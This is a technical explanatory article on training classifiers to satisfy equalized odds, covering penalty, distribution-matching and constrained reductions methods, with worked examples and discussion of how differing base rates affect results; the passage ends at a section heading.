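# Training classifiers for equalized odds: methods, costs to predictive performance, and results under different base rates

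## Equalized odds, base rates and where training methods intervene

Equalized odds is a statistical fairness criterion for classifiers, programs that sort cases into a positive and a negative class, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and those who will not. A classifier meets the criterion if its false positive and false negative rates are each the same in every demographic group. Models trained only to predict well often fail to meet it. Since 2016, researchers have developed many training methods that bring models closer to it, usually with some loss of predictive performance.

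A group's base rate, which clinical papers call prevalence, is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Base rates tend to differ between demographic groups. They can differ between men and women at one hospital, between two hospitals, or between the year a model is trained and the year it is used. A method that narrows the gap in error rates between groups at one set of base rates may not do so at another.

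### A worked example

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that receives more mortgage applications than it can investigate. The bank trains a classifier to pick out applicants likely to repay on time and tests it on 8,000 past applications from two groups, experienced workers and young workers. The counts for one possible classifier are as follows.

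| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Repaid, labelled positive (true positives) | 1,400 | 140 |
| Repaid, labelled negative (false negatives) | 600 | 60 |
| Did not repay, labelled positive (false positives) | 400 | 460 |
| Did not repay, labelled negative (true negatives) | 3,600 | 1,340 |
| Base rate | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
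| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. Among experienced workers that is 1,400 out of 2,000, and among young workers 140 out of 200, so both groups have a TPR of 0.70. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive. That is 400 out of 4,000 among experienced workers and 460 out of 1,800 among young workers.

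Equalized odds requires both the TPR and the FPR to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal TPRs. This classifier's TPRs are equal but its FPRs differ by 0.156, so it satisfies equal opportunity and violates equalized odds. The equalized-odds gap measures the size of the violation. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to an open-source Python library, defines it as the larger of the TPR difference and the FPR difference, which is about 0.16 here. With three or more groups, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest.

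Some studies measure the gap differently, and gaps from different papers are comparable only if their definitions match. AIF360, another open-source toolkit, has a function that averages the two differences and keeps their signs. For the bank it would return 0.08, half the figure above. For a classifier whose TPR was ten points lower for young workers and whose FPR was ten points higher, it would return zero because the two differences cancel.

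Which outcome is coded as positive affects equal opportunity but not equalized odds. In lending data, some researchers code repayment as positive and others code default. When default is positive, equal opportunity constrains the treatment of people who default and leaves those who repay unprotected.

The bank could close its gap by switching to another classifier from the same example, with the same true positives but 1,200 false positives among experienced workers and 540 among young workers. Both FPRs are then 0.30, and equalized odds holds exactly. But neither group's error rate improves, and the share of correct labels drops from 81% to 70%. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. This invented case is extreme because the FPR rises in both groups, but it shows that a gap of zero does not rule out levelling down.

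### Where the criterion came from

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity under those names. Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group. Their definition is that Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. For two classes this means

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, for y = 1 and for y = 0,

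where the case y = 1 gives equal TPRs and y = 0 gives equal FPRs.

Hardt and his co-authors criticized an older requirement, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), under which a classifier must label the same share of each group positive. First, a bank could select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass if the percentages matched. Second, even a perfect predictor fails the requirement when base rates differ. In the bank's case, it would accept 33% of the experienced workers and 10% of the young ones. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) restates a bound from earlier work that, under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For the bank, that minimum is 0.23, however good its data. Equalized odds imposes no such minimum,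 because a perfect predictor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group.

The two requirements also pull apart for imperfect classifiers. A group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of its two rates:

acceptance rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

With a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30 in every group, the bank's second classifier accepts 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. Bargh and colleagues prove that a classifier with equalized odds can have equal acceptance rates only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. If the TPR equals the FPR, the classifier's labels carry no information about who will repay.

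Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They chose score thresholds for four racial groups to maximise a lender's profit under each constraint. One threshold for everybody kept 99.3% of the attainable profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal acceptance rates 69.8%. Equalized odds therefore kept more profit than equal acceptance rates, the requirement it was meant to replace, but still lost about a fifth. The figures assume that a bad loan costs the lender about four and a half times as much as turning away a good customer, and they come from a fixed score that could not be retrained. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, return to the same data and warn that adjusting thresholds alone may overstate the loss from a constraint. A model trained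 with the constraint might do better, and much of the later research on training methods tests whether it does.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, independently arrived at nearly the same idea and called a violation "disparate mistreatment". In their smallest example, two men and two women among six pedestrians carry an illegal weapon. A classifier that stops all the men and two of the women, only one of whom is armed, misses none of the armed men and half of the armed women. The term is broader than a violation of equalized odds because it also covers differences in the overall error rate and in the error rates among people the classifier gives the same label. When it refers to false positives and false negatives together, the two notions are equivalent. Similar criteria had already circulated among researchers on educational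 testing in the 1960s and 1970s.

Both papers treat the recorded outcome as the truth, which is reasonable when the outcome is whether a loan was repaid but much less so when it is a past manager's hiring decision. If the labels are biased, equal error rates measured against them are weak evidence that the classifier is fair.

A more basic objection to equalized odds is that when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor will generally have different error rates in different groups, so forcing those rates to be equal makes the model worse for somebody. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan answer that the criterion draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, often a group that is already disadvantaged, and gives the model's owner a reason to collect better data on that group. This answer has some force, but it is strongest when better data can be collected. When it can't, the objection stands,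 and it becomes important to know how much performance is lost.

The same studies often use two other criteria. Equal predictive value requires that the same share of people labelled positive be truly positive in every group. Calibration requires that scores match actual rates, so that, for example, 30% of the people given a score of 0.3 turn out positive. Calibration by group requires this within each group. Equalized odds generally conflicts with equal predictive value when base rates differ. With the bank's second classifier, 54% of the experienced workers labelled positive repay, compared with 21% of the young workers labelled positive.

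### Before, during or after training

Methods for reaching a fairness criterion differ in the point at which they intervene.

Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by transforming the features so that they contain less information about group membership. Whoever trains the model can then use any algorithm.

In-processing changes the training procedure. The developer may add a penalty for unequal error rates to the training loss, constrain how much the error rates can differ, or train a second model, an adversary, that tries to guess the group from the classifier's output. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that in-processing can preserve the most performance, because training optimises the model with the criterion already in place. However, the developer needs access to the raw data and the training code, and many of the methods work only with certain kinds of model.

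Post-processing adjusts a trained model's output without changing the model. Hardt and his co-authors proposed its main form, threshold adjustment, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. This method doesn't require knowledge of the model's inner workings, and when applied to an ideal score, it yields the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds. But the user must know each person's group at the moment of decision, and that information is sometimes missing or illegal to use. For this reason, Zafar and colleagues built their criterion into training, so their classifier needs group labels only in the training data.

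The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook chapter, places resampling the training data somewhere between pre-processing and constrained training. A practical way to judge how much predictive performance an in-processing method loses is to compare it with both the unconstrained model, meaning the same kind of model trained for predictive performance alone, and that unconstrained model with its thresholds adjusted.

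### Measuring what a method costs

The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly, but it misleads when positives are rare. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, a classifier that labels every patient negative is 98% accurate. Similarly, a rule that rejected every applicant to the bank would be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 70% for the classifier with equalized odds. Among young workers, it would be right 90% of the time. The rule would also satisfy equalized odds, since its TPR and FPR are both zero in each group. A useless model can therefore have both high accuracy and a tiny gap between groups.

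Many clinical studies instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the decision threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rejecting everyone does not raise a classifier's AUROC. But AUROC describes the ranking across all thresholds, whereas the equalized-odds gap is measured at the threshold in use, so the two results describe somewhat different things when a paper reports both.

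AUROC computed over all groups together is also sensitive to base rates. If the bank's score were based only on whether an applicant was an experienced worker, it would still reach an AUROC of 0.61, because experienced workers repay more often. Equalized odds prohibits ranking people by group in this way, so part of the AUROC that a model loses in fairness training may have come from such ranking. AUROC within a single group doesn't have this problem, so it is useful to have AUROC for each group as well as for all groups together.

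Calibration is also a measure of performance when a doctor or lender reads the score as a probability. Ordinary training often produces scores that are roughly calibrated by group, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show for a standard model that predicts income from US census data. Fairness training can therefore damage calibration that the unconstrained model already had, and this damage may not show up in accuracy or AUROC.

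### Three meanings of "different base rates"

Authors who write that their method copes with different base rates may have any of three situations in mind.

"Different base rates" most often means that the base rates differ between groups within one dataset, as they do for the bank's two groups. The developer trains and tests on data with the same difference, and the question is how small the gap in error rates between the groups can become and how much predictive performance is lost in reducing it.

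Some researchers retrain a method on several datasets whose base rates differ. Parikh and colleagues do this with five public tabular datasets. They use each dataset unchanged, then with the groups' base rates made equal, then after deleting 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group that originally had the lower base rate. They train a new model on each version, and the training and test data for that version have the same base rates. Such an experiment shows how a method responds to a range of conditions, but it cannot show what happens to a deployed model when base rates change, because the model is retrained each time.

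A trained model may also be used where base rates differ from those in its training data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose model satisfied equalized odds on data from 2019. By 2023, the disease it predicts has become much more common in one demographic group but no more common in another. The paper studies prevalence shift, in which P(Y | A) changes while P(X | Y, A) stays fixed, where X is the patient's features. Sick and healthy patients in each group look the same as before, and only their proportions change. Moving a model to another hospital often changes the equipment, referral habits and ways of recording a diagnosis as well as the base rates, and the assumption that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed then no longer holds.

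The last two situations are easy to confuse because researchers can create either one by deleting records. They test retraining if they remove positives from the whole dataset before training, and prevalence shift if they remove them only from the test set of an existing model. The resulting tables can look identical, but a small equalized-odds gap after retraining is no evidence that a hospital's existing model will keep a small gap when prevalence changes.

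## Adding an equalized-odds penalty to the training loss

The most direct in-processing method adds a term for unequal error rates to the quantity that training minimises:

objective = ordinary loss + λ × fairness penalty.

The ordinary loss measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is usually cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each person's true label. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much the fairness term counts. Setting λ = 0 gives the unconstrained model. Retraining at several larger values gives models with smaller gaps and usually worse predictions. A developer can use these models to draw a trade-off curve, which shows the best predictive performance reached at each size of gap.

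### Why the penalty uses scores instead of decisions

Most models are trained by gradient descent, which cannot use the equalized-odds gap itself as a penalty. Gradient descent computes how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. The gap depends on rates such as the true positive rate, which is the share of positives whose scores exceed a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a positive's score rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the rate stays the same, so the gradient is zero and does not reflect that the change was in the right direction. When a score crosses 0.5, the rate jumps and the gradient is undefined.

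Developers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the gap. The simplest one replaces each yes-or-no decision with the predicted probability. A group's soft TPR is the average score of its actual positives, and its soft FPR is the average score of its actual negatives. For two groups the penalty is then

|soft TPR of A − soft TPR of B| + |soft FPR of A − soft FPR of B|.

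Without the second term, this is a penalty for equal opportunity. Adding the two differences is more practical than taking the larger one, because the larger one alone provides no gradient for reducing the other. Some developers square the differences so that the gradient shrinks as a gap closes. The penalty can also be applied to tasks with more than one label per person. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty on group gaps in pixel-level TPR and FPR as a baseline.

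### An example with eight people

Suppose a model has given these scores to eight people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of actual positives | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Scores of actual negatives | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| Soft TPR | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Soft FPR | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| TPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The soft TPR gap is 0.3 and the soft FPR gap is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.4. The cross-entropy is about 0.386, so the objective with λ = 1 is about 0.786. At this threshold, the actual TPR gap is 0.5 and the actual FPR gap is zero, so the surrogate understates the TPR gap and overstates the FPR gap.

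Each part of the objective pushes the scores in its own direction.

| | Cross-entropy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A's positives | up | down |
| A's negatives | down | down |
| B's positives | up | up |
| B's negatives | down | up |

For A's negatives and B's positives, the penalty speeds up changes that also make the model more accurate. For the other two cells it works against accuracy. Which force wins depends on λ. Raising A's top score of 0.9 slightly lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.14 and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.5, so once λ exceeds about 0.28 training lowers that score. Above about 0.36, it lowers both of A's positives and raises both of B's negatives. (This treats the eight scores as free to move separately. In a real model they share parameters, so changing one score usually changes others.)

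Training could remove the soft TPR gap by raising the scores of B's positives to 0.9 and 0.7 or by lowering those of A's positives to 0.6 and 0.4. Either change reduces the penalty from 0.4 to 0.1 and closes the real TPR gap, but the first gives both groups a TPR of 1 and the second gives both a TPR of 0.5. Only the ordinary loss distinguishes the two outcomes. Cross-entropy falls to 0.265 in the first and rises to 0.506 in the second. If the features contain enough information to recognise B's positives, the ordinary loss will favour recognising them. If they don't, the only way to reduce the penalty may be to lower A's scores, which would be levelling down.

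### Covariance with group membership

Zafar and colleagues built an early surrogate for logistic regression and other models that separate the classes with a boundary. Let z be 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and let d be a person's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the side that the classifier labels positive. For false negatives, define g = min(0, d) for each actual positive and g = 0 for everyone else. The surrogate is the covariance between group and g,

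(1/N) × Σ (z − z̄) × g,

where N is the number of people and z̄ is the average of z. The version for false positives uses g = min(0, −d) for actual negatives. To pursue equalized odds, a developer needs both. Zafar and colleagues used the covariances as constraints, but their absolute values or squares would also work as penalties.

Only mistakes contribute to this surrogate. In the eight-person example, only B's positive at 0.4 contributes to the false-negative version, and nobody contributes to the false-positive version, which matches the real FPR gap of zero. However, the surrogate weights each mistake by its distance from the decision boundary. One positive far below the boundary in one group can offset four just below it in the other, so two groups can have a covariance of zero and very different false-negative rates.

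The formula has a further problem when base rates differ. Because the sum runs over everyone in the dataset, the covariance is zero when the base rate multiplied by the average g among actual positives is the same in both groups. In the previous section's bank example, the base rates were 0.33 for experienced workers and 0.10 for young workers. A covariance of zero would then require the average shortfall among young workers who would repay to be more than three times that among experienced workers who would repay. The synthetic tests by Zafar and colleagues could not reveal this because each group had a base rate of one half. Computing the covariance separately among actual positives and actual negatives removes the problem.

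Those synthetic tests show why it matters whether a method constrains one error rate or both. In one dataset, the unconstrained model made more false positives in one group (30% against 14%) and more false negatives in the other (31% against 12%). Constraining either rate closed both gaps, because the same shift of the decision boundary corrected both. In another dataset, one group had higher rates of both false positives (33% against 8%) and false negatives (26% against 12%). Constraining one rate could then widen the gap in the other, and constraining both greatly reduced accuracy. One would expect this second pattern when a model has worse information about one group.

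### Matching whole score distributions

Two groups can have the same soft TPR, which is the average score of their positives, but different TPRs once a threshold is applied. Suppose group A's positives score 0.9 and 0.3, and group B's score 0.65 and 0.55. Both soft TPRs are 0.6, so the soft gap is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 A's TPR is 0.5 and B's is 1.

One remedy is to match the two groups' entire score distributions, separately among positives and among negatives. The TPRs and FPRs are then equal at every threshold. This condition is stricter than equalized odds at the threshold in use, so it may reduce predictive performance more.

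Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common measure of how far apart two sets of scores are. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If a and a′ are scores from group A, and b and b′ are scores from group B, then

MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

The MMD is zero if scores are as similar across the groups as they are within them. For the four scores above, a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²), with length l = 0.5 gives an MMD of about 0.21, so this penalty is positive even though the difference in averages is zero.

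Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, introduced this penalty at Google under the name MinDiff:

objective = ordinary loss + λ × MMD(scores of A's negatives, scores of B's negatives).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty used by Prost and colleagues compares groups' score distributions among actual negatives only, so it targets the false positive rate (FPR) alone. Their paper calls this equality of opportunity, treating the positive label as the undesirable outcome. An earlier version penalised the correlation between score and group among negatives. They compared the two penalties on Adult, a US census dataset, using a small neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate and its FPRs for men and women differed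 by 0.12. The correlation penalty reduced the gap to 0.02 at best, which lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. MMD reduced it to less than 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%. In one of Google's own classifiers, the protected group's FPR was 5.2 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.8 times with MMD, with no reported loss of performance.

These results don't measure the TPR gap, which the penalty may have left unchanged or widened. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends MinDiff to equalized odds simply by adding a matching term for each remaining label. With more than two groups, it matches each group to the overall distribution.

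### Measures of dependence and the Cauchy-Schwarz regularizer

Another family of penalties measures how strongly scores depend on group membership. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) starts from two tables. K holds the similarity between every two people's scores, and L holds the similarity between their group memberships. The estimate is

HSIC = (1/N²) × trace(KHLH),

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. HSIC is large when people with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. Computed over everybody, it targets demographic parity. To target equalized odds, a developer has to compute it separately among positives and among negatives.

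Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, proposed a penalty that uses the same three averages as MMD but takes their logarithms:

D = log(average k(a, a′)) + log(average k(b, b′)) − 2 × log(average k(a, b)).

A kernel turns each group's scores into a vector. MMD is the squared distance between the two vectors, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between them and ignores differences in their length. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for normal distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, and they call this a tighter bound. Being smaller is a weak reason to prefer a measure, since multiplying the Kullback-Leibler divergence by one half would also produce a measure that is never larger.

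The experimental results are stronger. Liu and colleagues trained small neural networks on ten random splits of each dataset. The table below shows their results on Adult, in percentage points, with gender as the group. It omits the FPR gap because the main results cover only demographic parity and the TPR gap.

| | Accuracy | Difference in acceptance rates | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
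| Difference in average scores | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

On the Adult dataset, all five penalties brought acceptance rates for men and women closer together, but four of them widened the gap in true positive rate (TPR). Men in Adult are more often high earners than women, so equalizing acceptance rates conflicts with equalizing error rates. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty was the only one that did not widen the TPR gap on Adult. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, it cut the TPR gap between racial groups from 19.4 points to about 1.5, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.6%.

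It is less clear whether the divergence itself produced the improvement. The penalty Liu and colleagues trained with compares the groups' scores without regard to the true label, so it does not directly target equal TPRs. Their MMD baseline compares the network's internal representations instead of its scores, so it differs from MinDiff. They also did not compare against a penalty on the soft TPR gap, the most natural alternative.

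### Optimal transport for boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence, remain a standard choice for tabular data. Each new tree needs the first and second derivatives of the objective for every training case. In *OT-FairBoost*, Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) derive both derivatives for a penalty based on optimal transport, the way of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

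For two equally large sets of scores, the calculation is short. Sort both sets, pair the highest with the highest and so on down, and average the squared differences. The result is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. In the eight-person example, A's positives at 0.9 and 0.7 pair with B's at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.09, and the negatives give 0.01. If T(s) is the score in the other group at the same rank as s, and n is the number of people in the cell, the derivative for one person is

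(2/n) × (s − T(s)).

Each person's score therefore moves towards that of their counterpart in the other group, and faster the further apart they are.

Shilova and colleagues tested the equalized-odds version of the penalty on census records of 34,003 people in Tennessee, with income above $50,000 as the label and sex as the group. The penalty reduced the equalized-odds gap from 22.7 points in the unconstrained model to 3.1. AUROC stayed at 88.5%, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of positive predictions that are correct as the threshold changes, went from 77.3% to 77.4%. FairGBM, which trains boosted trees under constraints, reached a gap of 9.2 points with a precision-recall area of 76.2%.

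The gap narrowed substantially with no loss on either performance measure, but neither one shows how many more mistakes the model makes at the threshold where the gap narrowed. The figures also come from the best of 100 random configurations for each method, chosen by a score that combines performance and fairness.

### The distance between the surrogate and the real gap

A low penalty value is useful only if the real gap is small too. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026), which penalises differences in average scores, warns that reducing its penalty may not reduce the gap in decisions. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) computed the real demographic-parity gap for a family of linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, and compared it with several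 surrogates. Neither a linear surrogate nor one like that used by Zafar and colleagues followed the real gap closely. A steeper curve, tanh(c × max(0, f)), where f is the model's output, followed it much better.

As the steepness c grows, the curve approaches the step from 0 to 1 that a real decision makes, and the gradient problem returns. Setting c to 50 in the eight-person example means subtracting 0.5 from each score, multiplying the result by 50 and passing it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The surrogate TPR gap is then 0.50 and the surrogate FPR gap 0.003, almost exactly the real values. But the gradient for the positive in A who scored 0.9 is less than a millionth, and nearly all the gradient is on the people who scored 0.4 or 0.6.

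Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, measured how much the steepness of the surrogate curve matters. They trained models on Adult and on a dataset of law students, requiring one group's acceptance rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's, and then checked whether the models' actual decisions met that target. Models trained with an ordinary sigmoid fell well short, while those trained with a smoothed step function came close. When they made both curves 50 times steeper, the actual decisions matched the target closely, and they report no added difficulty in training. Their tests concern acceptance rates, but the same curves work for equalized odds if the averages are computed separately for each label.

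A bound explains the result. If every surrogate value lies within γ of 0 or 1, each group's average is off by at most γ, so the real gap exceeds the surrogate gap by at most 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state the bound as γ, which is too small. If the surrogate values are all 0.9 in one group and all 0.1 in the other, γ is 0.1, but the real gap of 1 exceeds the surrogate gap of 0.8 by 0.2. The bound doesn't hold for a linear surrogate, because its values have no upper or lower limit.

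The fairness surrogate also has to fit the ordinary loss. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out when minimising a smooth objective would, with unlimited data, lead to the same decisions as minimising the objective it replaces. Roughly, the fairness surrogate and the ordinary loss must be equally steep at the decision threshold. If the fairness surrogate is twice as steep there, training acts as though λ were twice as large.

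### Choosing the penalty weight

No value of λ suits all methods, because the penalties have different units. In the eight-person example, the absolute soft gaps add up to 0.4 and the squared ones to 0.10. Developers usually search for a suitable λ. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a common procedure, which is to retrain the model for each λ on a grid and keep the smallest value that meets the fairness limit.

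Fairness does not always improve steadily as the penalty weight λ increases. On Adult, Liu and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the difference in acceptance rates from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but fairness worsened at 0.1. Khatti and colleagues found on the law-student data that a heavier penalty did not always produce a fairer model. Shilova and colleagues, however, report that their boosted trees responded smoothly to λ. Padh and colleagues avoid λ by looking, at each training step, for an update that lowers both the loss and the penalty, but this gives the developer less direct control over how much accuracy to give up.

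If λ is too large, the objective can also have no minimum. Song and colleagues study fairness terms that decrease as a signed difference between the groups grows. With a linear surrogate and a large λ, the fairness term falls faster than the ordinary loss rises as scores become more extreme, so the objective decreases without limit. Penalties on an absolute or squared gap avoid this problem because they cannot drop below zero.

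The effect of λ also depends on the base rate, because the ordinary loss averages over everyone, while the penalty averages within each combination of group and label. When positives become rarer, each one counts for more in the penalty but not in the loss. Song and colleagues' formula for equal opportunity gives the exact size of the effect. When the model knows each person's group, the ideal solution is a separate threshold for each group, and the distance between the thresholds depends on λ divided by the overall base rate. Suppose false positives and false negatives count equally and each group supplies half of the positives. With λ = 0.1 and a base rate of 50%, the thresholds are 0.56 for the group with the higher TPR and 0.45 for the other. If the base rate falls to 10% and λ stays the same, the thresholds become 1.0 and 0.33, and the model accepts nobody from the first group. A developer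 who retrains on data with a different base rate should therefore search for λ again.

### Batches and small groups

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, and the penalty at each step is calculated from one batch. This works poorly when a combination of group and label is rare. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) applied MinDiff to actual positives in CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and gender as the group. About 15% of the people are blond and 6% of those are men, so blond men make up 0.9% of the data. A random batch of 128 contains about one blond man on average, and nearly a third of such batches contain none, as do 93% of batches of eight.

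If a batch contains only one blond man, the penalty uses his score as the average for his whole group. If scores among blond people have a standard deviation of 0.25, the batch will show a soft gap of about 0.2 on average even when the true gap is zero. The penalty then pulls his score towards the women's average, although there is no true gap to correct. Veldanda and colleagues found that MinDiff's results were very sensitive to batch size in smaller networks. In networks large enough to fit every training label, the penalty had almost no effect.

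Khatti and colleagues prove that drawing a fixed number of people from each group makes the gradient of the soft gap correct on average. For equalized odds, the same argument applies if the numbers are fixed for each combination of group and label. It does not apply to the squared gap, which random noise biases upward. Fixing these numbers also changes the base rates within the batch. If the ordinary loss uses the same batch without reweighting, the model learns from the wrong base rates and its predicted probabilities will be off. Drawing a separate batch for the penalty is safer.

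For very small groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes to penalise only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. In a simplified version of its method, each subgroup contributes

max(0, |gap| − z × standard error),

where z sets how strong the evidence must be. This stops training from chasing noise. The price is that a real gap in a small group goes unpenalised until there are enough data to detect it, and a low base rate makes that wait longer, because the standard error of a TPR depends on the number of actual positives.

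## Constrained optimisation and adversarial training

With a fixed penalty, a developer chooses λ and learns how large a gap remains only after training the model. In constrained training, the developer first sets the largest acceptable violation, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the classifier meets that limit. Adversarial training replaces the penalty formula with a second model, which learns to detect differences between the groups while the classifier trains.

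### The constrained problem

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, introduced a constrained method that turns fair classification into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. For a classifier h, the equalized-odds version is

minimise error(h) subject to |P(h = 1 | Y = y, A = a) − P(h = 1 | Y = y)| ≤ ε

for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

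The allowed violation ε limits how far each group's TPR and FPR may differ from the overall TPR and FPR. The equalized-odds gap compares the groups with each other, so it can be larger than ε. If two groups have equal numbers of positives, ε = 0.05 allows their TPRs to differ by 0.10. If one group has 90% of the positives, the overall TPR is close to that group's TPR, and the two groups' TPRs can differ by only about 0.056. The same ε can therefore allow a different gap when base rates change.

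Each absolute value stands for two constraints, one against a rate that is too high and one against a rate that is too low. Two groups and two labels make eight constraints. The method attaches a weight λₖ to each of them and combines everything in a Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − ε), with every λₖ ≥ 0 and Σ λₖ ≤ B.

The algorithm finds the classifier that minimises L when the weights are chosen to maximise it. With fixed weights, this would be another penalty method. While the classifier violates a constraint, increasing λₖ raises L, so the weight on that constraint grows. Once the classifier meets the constraint with slack, λₖ shrinks towards zero and the constraint no longer reduces accuracy. The cap B keeps the weights finite.

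Equal opportunity and demographic parity fit the same form, but calibration and equal predictive value don't, because they average over people the classifier has selected.

### One round of reweighting

The search is a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor. Each round has three steps.

1. The auditor sets the weights to λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), where every θ starts at zero.
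2. The learner trains a classifier that minimises L for those weights.
3. The auditor measures the classifier's actual error rates and adds η × (violationₖ − ε) to each θₖ, where η is a step size.

Each constraint's weight is proportional to the exponential of its θ, so a constraint that the classifier keeps violating soon takes most of the total weight. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the method exponentiated gradient.

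Step 2 needs no gradient of the gap. For a person in group a with true label y, the constraints change the cost of a positive label by

λ(a,y) / p(a,y) − Σ λ(a′,y) / p(y),

where λ(a,y) is the weight on "too high" minus the weight on "too low", the sum runs over the groups, and the p's are shares of the training data. The learner gives each person whichever label is cheaper and a training weight equal to the difference between the two costs. Any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can do the rest.

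The eight people from the previous section can illustrate this method. Group A's positives scored 0.9 and 0.7 and its negatives 0.4 and 0.2. Group B's positives scored 0.6 and 0.4 and its negatives 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the learner can choose only one threshold for these scores, with ε = 0.05, η = 2 and B = 2.

In the first round all the weights are equal and cancel out, so the learner solves the unconstrained problem. It chooses a threshold of 0.5 and makes one mistake, the positive in B who scored 0.4. (A threshold of 0.35 would also make one mistake.) The TPR is 1 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.75 overall, so group A is 0.25 above the overall rate and group B is 0.25 below it. The auditor's update then gives these costs.

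| | Cost of a positive label | Cost of a negative label | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's positives | 0.87 | 1 | 0.13 |
| A's negatives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B's positives | −0.87 | 1 | 1.87 |
| B's negatives | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Missing one of B's positives now carries a penalty of 1.87, so the learner lowers the threshold to 0.35. Both TPRs become 1, but the new threshold also accepts A's negative at 0.4, which creates an FPR gap of 0.5. The auditor then shifts weight to the FPR constraints. With a larger B, the adjustment could exceed 1, and the learner would treat A's positives as negatives.

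### Why the output is a mixture

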